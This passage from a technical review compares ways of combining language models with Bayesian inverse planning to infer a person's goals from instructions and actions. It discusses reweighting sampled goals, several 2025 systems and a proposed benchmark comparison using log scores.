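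For example, after a person places "i" on top of "nk", the letter model may suggest "pink". If the person then puts "t" on top of the "p" block, "pink" still fits the letters already stacked, but the planner gives it a low weight because someone spelling "pink" wouldn't cover the block they need next.

Reweighting helped most when the proposals were poor. With ten samples, it raised the average probability of the true word from 0.072 to 0.156 for a proposal method that completed any tower on the table, and from 0.139 to 0.184 for one that completed the most recently stacked tower. These probabilities are low because the participants and the models had to guess from unfinished words.

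The system also suggests new words after every action. In some scenarios, the first few moves pointed to a plausible but wrong word. A system that drew its candidates only at the start could never recover from this, but new suggestions can add the true goal later. The same would apply to translations. If a person's movements don't fit any of the sampled readings, the assistant can sample again with the movements described in the prompt.

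Considering fewer goals saves a lot of computation. With 800 possible words, ten actions and 100 search steps per plan update, exact inference takes 800,000 search steps. Ten samples take at most 64,000, even though the system has to simulate each new suggestion from the beginning.

Three systems from 2025 use large language models to supply hypotheses, then weight them by the agent's behaviour rather than by the words of an instruction. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025) have the language model generate hypotheses and likelihood functions, from which an inverse planning model computes the posterior. In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025), the language model writes Python programs that describe how an agent behaves, and SMC reweights them by how well they predict its actions. Each program specifies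 the agent's behaviour directly, so the method doesn't need a planner. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) uses a planner to score programs that might explain a demonstration, and rules out any program whose goal the demonstration doesn't achieve.

### Advice about unknown rules

The closest recent system to the full combination infers the rules of a game instead of a person's goal. Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025), in *Language and Experience*, studied ten simple video games in which the player sees coloured squares and has to discover what they do. Some players also received a message of advice from someone who had played before. Each hypothesis is a complete set of rules written as a program, and the system combines experience E and language L to infer the rules T:

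P(T | E, L) ∝ P(E | T) × P(L | T) × P(T)

Given a description of the rules, Llama 3.1 70B estimates P(L|T), the probability that someone who believed those rules would write the exact message observed. The same model also suggests new rules by reading the message and answering multiple-choice questions, such as what happens when the player touches a yellow square. The probability of each suggestion gives equal weight to these answers and to a proposal method that ignores the message, so the language model cannot exclude a rule entirely.

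The suggestions mattered more than the scores. The researchers measured learning on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards completing more levels with fewer lives. Removing the suggestions lowered the result by 0.058, leaving it 0.030 above learning from experience alone, so about two thirds of the benefit of advice depended on having the model suggest rules. This makes sense because accurate scores help little if the search never reaches the right rules. Even a game with five kinds of object has more than 10²⁰ possible sets of rules, and the system keeps only 20 of them at a time. The researchers didn't test suggestions without scores, so the experiment doesn't show how much scoring adds once the suggestions are good.

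The way this system accepts suggestions could also reintroduce double counting. It changes one rule at a time and accepts the change with a probability that depends on how much more probable the new rules are than the old ones. The standard method also corrects for how often the language model suggests each change, but the acceptance rule that Colas and colleagues give does not. If two sets of rules are equally probable and the language model suggests them 80% and 20% of the time, a search using only this rule will spend 80% of its time on the first, instead of the half it would spend with the correction. The effect on the game results may be small, because the player plans with only the most probable set of rules. It would matter more to an assistant that used the frequencies as probabilities.

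### Which method suits which task

No experiment settles which method is best, but the way each one works gives some grounds for choosing.

Direct scoring is safer when there are few goals, because an assistant that checks every goal, as CLIPS does in the grid, can't miss the true one because of a bad translation. Checking every goal becomes impractical when goals are combinations of items. If a person might want any three of 30 kinds of kitchen item, there are 4,060 goals, and each needs its own plan and set of commands. Translating "get the forks and knives" into a requirement that the goal include both items reduces the number to 28. The assistant can then score the instruction under those 28 goals, plus a few others in case the translation is wrong.

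Translation is better suited than scoring to instructions that change the rules. If keys in a game open only doors of a different colour, a planner can't predict what a person would do until it has that rule, and a program that lists commands from existing plans won't produce it. A translator can supply the rule, although NIPE treats the translation as certain. Colas and colleagues treat rules as hypotheses, so players can learn from experience that a message is mistaken, but only if they do something that tests it. In one game, the human and the model that were wrongly told green blocks were dangerous both avoided them for the first three rounds, while other players touched them five times on average.

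An assistant can also use different methods for different sentences. Translation suits descriptions of the room or the rules, because the planner needs these in formal notation. Scoring suits a short request such as "get me the red key", because the assistant doesn't have to settle on one key when the words don't specify which.

The choice often depends on whether the model provides token probabilities. Translation works with any model that returns text, since the assistant can estimate q(z|u) by counting samples. Counting is impractical for scoring, because a sentence with a likelihood of 0.02 would take 50 samples on average to appear once, and most sentences are far less probable. Without token probabilities, scoring can instead use a coarser rating in words, as Kim and colleagues did.

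The amount of computation depends on how many candidates the assistant considers and how often it repeats the inference. Scoring the 2,800 commands in the earlier example takes far more computation than drawing ten translations and scoring the distinct ones, although scoring a sentence is faster than writing one of the same length because the model can process all the words at once. Colas and colleagues identify language scoring as their system's computational bottleneck. When the player loses a life, the system runs 20 rounds of inference. In each round it makes five attempts to change each of its 20 sets of rules, so it has to score 2,000 proposed sets.

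Translation has an advantage if a person must check the interpretation before the assistant acts. A formula such as `(has person key1)` shows that the assistant has settled on a particular key, and the person can correct it. Direct scoring can show the most probable commands, but a person can't tell from a likelihood of 0.02 why the model assigned it, and can change it only by changing the model or the prompt. Sampling and reweighting keeps a readable list of candidates, each with a weight. Most people would need the list in plain language whichever method produced it, and plain language can hide the same distinctions as the paraphrases described earlier.

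### A fair comparison

No study appears to compare translation with direct scoring using the same planner and language model. The literal listener in the CLIPS experiments also uses scoring, so it isn't a translation baseline. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues chose scoring because it let them combine words and actions in a Bayesian way. A translator whose outputs serve as weighted evidence can do that too, but they didn't test one. NIPE and LIRAS were compared mainly with language models that answer directly. The ablation by Colas and colleagues keeps scoring in both versions.

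The 55 problems and public code from CLIPS would be a good starting point for a fair test. Every condition would use the same goals, planner, rationality parameter and record of the person's actions. The translator would write commands in the notation that CLIPS already uses, so that P(z|g) would also be the same throughout. Six conditions would separate the main effects:

| Condition | What it would help measure |
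|---|---|
| Actions only | How much the instruction adds |
| Most probable translation only | The cost of discarding other readings |
| Sampled translations, with q(z\|u) as the likelihood | The effect of the translator's prior |
| Sampled translations, reweighted by L(u\|z)/q(z\|u) | The cost of missing candidates |
| Direct scoring of every command | The result with no missing commands |
| Translations written by hand | The cost of translation errors |

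The handwritten translations should preserve the instruction's ambiguity. For "get me the red key", the correct translation has a variable that can stand for either key. If the handwritten translations did as well as direct scoring while the model's own did worse, a more accurate translator would be enough to match direct scoring. If direct scoring did better than the handwritten translations, the speaker's choice of words must contain evidence that the formulas leave out.

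Using one language model for both tasks is difficult because the best translator may be a poor scorer. CLIPS used base models for scoring, while models trained to follow instructions are usually easier to use as translators. With an open model available in both versions, researchers could test each method on each version. They should also compare the methods using equal compute and increasing numbers of goals, since scoring is likely to lose its advantage eventually as the list of goals grows.

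The main measure should be the log score, −log P(true goal), averaged over problems. Lower is better. In the example with the two red keys, where the true goal is B, a probability of 0.80 scores 0.22, 0.55 scores 0.60, and 0.19 scores 1.66. Counting how often the most probable goal is correct would treat 0.80 and 0.55 as equally good. A probability of zero has an infinite log score, so if only the top translation is kept, one mistake could make the whole average infinite. To prevent this, every condition should include the same small allowance for error.

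The test should also measure calibration, which needs far more than 55 problems. Researchers would need about 250 independent predictions with stated probabilities near 0.8 to check, to within 5 percentage points, whether those goals are correct 80% of the time. Predictions from the same problem aren't independent, because they share a person, goal and instruction.

Finally, real people should give the instructions while pursuing goals assigned by the researchers. Colas and colleagues found that their system learned more from advice written by a model than from advice written by people, even when the model based its advice on human players' games. The difference therefore probably came from the style of the messages. People used analogies, such as comparing an orange square to the Terminator, and described how confused they were. Instructions written by a language model would therefore probably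 make scoring look better than it is, especially if the same model did the scoring.
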